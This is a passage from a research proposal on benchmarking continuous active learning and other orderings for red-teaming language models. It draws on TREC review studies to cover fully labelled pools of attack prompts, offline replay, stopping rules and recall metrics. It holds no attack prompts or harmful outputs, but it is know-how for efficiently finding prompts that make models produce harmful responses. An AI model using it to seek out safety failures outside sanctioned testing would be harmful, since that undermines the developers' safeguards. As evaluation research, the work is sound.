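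Measuring recall after a fixed number of labels can give a very different impression of a method than measuring it when the method stops. One 2016 entry used the target method, which labels random documents before its search. For a topic with R relevant documents, it had found an average of 31% of them after 4R + 1,000 labels, while a similar entry using the knee method had found 93%. When they stopped, the two had found 93% and 95%. A test that counted only the labels from the ranked search would have missed the extra labeling that the random sample required.

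For part of the track, teams submitted their programs as virtual machines, which the organizers ran on an isolated computer. The teams got back only summary results. An AI developer could use the same arrangement to let outside researchers test their methods on its attack prompts without releasing the prompts or the harmful responses.

The track also showed how a head start can distort a comparison. Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017), in *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review*, examined a team that read an average of more than 100 documents per topic but did not submit all of them. On one topic with 38 relevant documents, the team read 83 and submitted the 38 it thought relevant. It was right about 33 of them, a recall of 87%. The track's AutoTAR baseline reached 97% when it was also allowed 83 documents. Over all topics, the baseline led the team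 by 71% to 67% before this adjustment, a difference that chance could explain, and by 79% to 67% after it. A red-teaming test should therefore count every query that a method relies on, including those that found its seed.

Another problem was that assessors had not read every document, and the server treated unread ones as irrelevant. For one team, 41% of the top results were unread, compared with 12% for the baseline. A later check found that about 10% of that team's unread documents were relevant, too few to change the ranking of the teams. Running every attack prompt in the pool would avoid this problem, although the judge would still make some errors.

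### Building a fully labelled pool

Broadwater and Broadwater have shown that researchers can collect this much data. They tried each of AIRBench's 5,694 prompts 150 times, which produced 854,100 responses per model.

Trying each prompt many times makes the labels more complete, but even 150 tries don't find every prompt that can make a model fail. Of the 84 prompts that had made Gemma fail in the earlier run of five tries, eight never did so in the separate run of 150. For Qwen, it was seven of 771.

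A larger pool with fewer tries per prompt would be more useful for testing CAL. At a prevalence of 0.05%, 5,694 prompts would contain only about three hits. Sending 50,000 prompts 17 times each would take 850,000 responses, about the same as before, but would include about 25 hits.

The server should store two labels for each response, one from the automated judge and one from a person where available. A search method would receive only the judge's label unless it used part of its review budget to get the human one, while the researchers would score the search on confirmed hits. With the example's judge and 0.2% of responses harmful, people would need to check about 10,000 flagged responses. This is a lot of work, but every later test could reuse the labels. Running a second judge over the stored responses would help find hits that the first judge missed. Researchers could also repeat the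 test with a different judge without calling the target model again, much as Wan and colleagues did when they gave the same responses to eight judges.

The target model has to stay the same while researchers collect responses. Broadwater and Broadwater used an outside provider and have no record of the exact model revisions it served. A new test should use a model whose weights the researchers hold, or one the developer agrees to freeze.

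### Replaying every method on the same outcomes

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury used this kind of offline replay for their airline agent. In each of 30 runs, a program shuffled the recorded trials of every task. Whenever a method chose a task, it got that task's next recorded outcome. All methods used the same random seed within a run, so two methods that chose the same task first saw the same result.

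In the test proposed here, a prompt would count as a hit in a run if the first response in its shuffled order was harmful, so the researchers would know the exact number of hits in every run. A second version could let methods resend a prompt to get its next stored response, and would count the prompt as a hit if any of its 17 responses was harmful.

Shared seeds remove much of the luck from the comparison. If a run contains an easy group of hits, every method can benefit from it, and the researchers can compare the methods run by run. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury did this with paired significance tests, corrected for multiple comparisons.

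Replay is valid only if the order of the tries doesn't affect their outcomes. This assumption is reasonable when each prompt starts a fresh conversation with an unchanged model. It fails if the provider blocks an account after repeated attacks or updates the model during testing. Replay also can't test tools that write new prompts during the search, because the server has no stored responses to those prompts.

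The red-teaming test needs several pools and several targets, not just more replays of one pool. Replaying the same 70 airline tasks in thirty shuffled orders can show that one method reliably beats another on those tasks, but not that it would win on different ones.

### Which orderings to compare

The table lists a reasonable set of rivals for CAL.

| Ordering | Next prompt | Learns from the target |
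|---|---|---|
| Random | Any untried prompt | No |
| Harm classifier | Highest harmfulness score | No |
| Strong language model | Highest predicted chance of a harmful response | No |
| Similarity | Closest to the known hits | From hits only |
| Ranker trained once | Highest score from a ranker trained on the first 1,000 labels | Once |
| CAL | Highest score from the latest ranker | After every batch |
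| Bandit | A prompt from a group chosen by Thompson sampling | After every batch |

The test needs a ranker trained only once, because comparing it with the continuously retrained ranker shows what retraining adds. Both rankers should start with the harm classifier's ordering and use its score as a feature, so that any gain over that ordering comes from the target's labels.

*A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (Huo, Parry and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple way to put such different methods into one program. At each step, a method either takes the next item from an existing ranked list or creates a new list and takes its first item. A fixed ordering creates one list and reads down it. CAL creates a new list each time it retrains, and a bandit chooses among several lists. The paper didn't test CAL or Thompson sampling, but in its tests of four other methods,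 the program that produced the rankings mattered as much as the method for choosing among them. All the learning methods in a red-teaming test should therefore use the same embeddings, or differences in the results may come from the embeddings rather than the methods.

They should also use the same batch size. Stored labels arrive instantly, so in a replay CAL could retrain after every response, but a batch of 20 would be more realistic.

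The strong language model should give each prompt a finely graded score rather than a yes or no, because a gain curve requires a full ranking. In the legal comparison that Cormack and Grossman reanalyzed, the language model's categories left only two usable cut-off points. The test must also count the cost of running the model. Huo and colleagues treat ranking as free compared with judging, but here the model would have to read all 50,000 prompts before the first query. If reading a prompt cost a tenth as much as a query, ranking them all would cost as much as 5,000 queries.

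### Adding the stopping rules

A fair test should run each ordering with three stopping rules: a fixed budget, the knee method, and a certification rule such as QBCB. With only one rule, an ordering could look better or worse than it is because of when the search stopped. Huo and colleagues, for example, stopped every search after a set number of irrelevant documents in a row. A method that switched between lists kept finding a relevant document before reaching that limit, so its search continued. It found more relevant documents than the other methods but also used more labels.

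The researchers can test all 21 combinations of seven orderings and three rules with seven searches. They can run each ordering once to the end of the pool, save the order and then work out where each rule would have stopped the search. Cormack and Grossman did this for their 555 topics, and Lewis and colleagues for their nine news categories.

The researchers should choose all settings on practice pools and not change them afterward. Broadwater and Broadwater compared 17 ranking methods on the same outcomes, and the one that scores best in such a comparison will usually look a little better than it is.

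### What to measure

The main outcome is the number of queries to reach 80% recall, including the queries for the seed and the random sample. Some searches with a fixed budget won't get there. If 20 of 30 runs reach the goal after an average of 12,000 queries and ten run out of budget, reporting 12,000 would be misleading. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) deals with a similar problem, attacks that never succeed within the permitted number of strategies, by using a Kaplan–Meier curve. This curve shows the share of runs still unfinished after each number of attempts. At each step, it multiplies the previous share by

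1 − d/n,

where n is the number of runs still going and d is the number that reach the goal at that step. In the example, the curve would end at one third.

Hits per 1,000 queries, measured at several budgets, would show which method is best for a team that can't afford high recall. For kinds of harm, Huang and colleagues suggest a score in their ProbeLLM paper that stops rewarding repeats:

Σ min(n, m),

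where n is the number of hits found of one kind, m is a cap, and the sum runs over all kinds. With a cap of three, 31 hits that all use one template would score 3. If ten used that template and the other 21 came from seven groups of three, the score would be 24. People should sort the hits into kinds before the replay, when nobody can know which method will find which.

The researchers should also report how many human labels each method used and how often it reached its target recall. Measuring how often a method reaches its target takes many runs. In an early test of one stopping rule, Cormack and Grossman met their recall goal on 29 of 30 topics, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 83% to 99.9%. For the QBCB rule, the researchers can draw 1,000 random samples from the stored pool without more labeling, which would measure a 95% success rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. The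 knee method stops at only one point in each saved search, so testing its reliability takes many different pools.

A count of successes and failures also treats 79% recall the same as 20%. Cormack and Grossman propose a loss of (1 − recall)², which is 0.04 at 79% recall and 0.64 at 20%.

### Varying prevalence and the target

Testing at a single prevalence could favour either side. The table shows how many queries the 14-hit sample takes in a pool of 50,000 prompts. The last column gives the number of queries needed, in random order, for a 95% chance of 80% recall.

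| Prevalence | Hits | Sample queries, on average | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 | 280 | 41,000 |
| 0.5% | 250 | 2,800 | 42,000 |
| 0.05% | 25 | 26,900 | 44,500 |

Testing only at a 5% failure rate would make the method look better than it would be for rare failures. At 5%, the sample requires very few queries and the ranker has thousands of hits to learn from. At 0.05%, the ranker would have very few hits, and even a perfect ordering could save only about 40% of the queries.

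Researchers can lower the prevalence by replacing randomly chosen hits with misses, which keeps the remaining hits about as easy to recognize as before. They should separately vary how hard the hits are to recognize. Yang and colleagues sorted news categories into nine bins, by three levels of prevalence and three of difficulty, and took five categories from each bin. They measured difficulty by training a classifier on a quarter of the documents and checking how well it ranked the rest.

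Removing some of a weak model's hits doesn't make it a substitute for a strong model, because the remaining hits may still be openly harmful requests, which a harm classifier can find without feedback. The test therefore needs at least one model with strong safety training, since that is the kind of target on which a red team would use the method.

### Which results would count?

The most important comparison is between CAL and the best fixed ordering, both with the QBCB rule, at 0.5% prevalence on a target with strong safety training. The researchers should use the practice pools to pick the best fixed ordering, and decide in advance how large a saving would matter, perhaps 10% of all queries.

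The result would support the method if CAL made that saving on most of the test pools, reached 80% recall in at least 95% of runs, and found as many kinds of harm as the fixed ordering. CAL would also have to beat the ranker trained once. If the two tied, learning from the target would be useful but continuous retraining would not.

Any of three results would count against CAL: it saves queries only at 5% prevalence, its lead disappears once people have checked the hits, or it only ties with plain similarity, which needs no trained ranker.

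CAL might also find more hits on a fixed budget but save no queries under the QBCB rule. That would support using CAL to find failures quickly, but not to guarantee recall. At 0.05% prevalence, this result would be hard to avoid because the rule's sample takes up most of the queries, so the fixed-budget comparison would be the better test of CAL's ordering.
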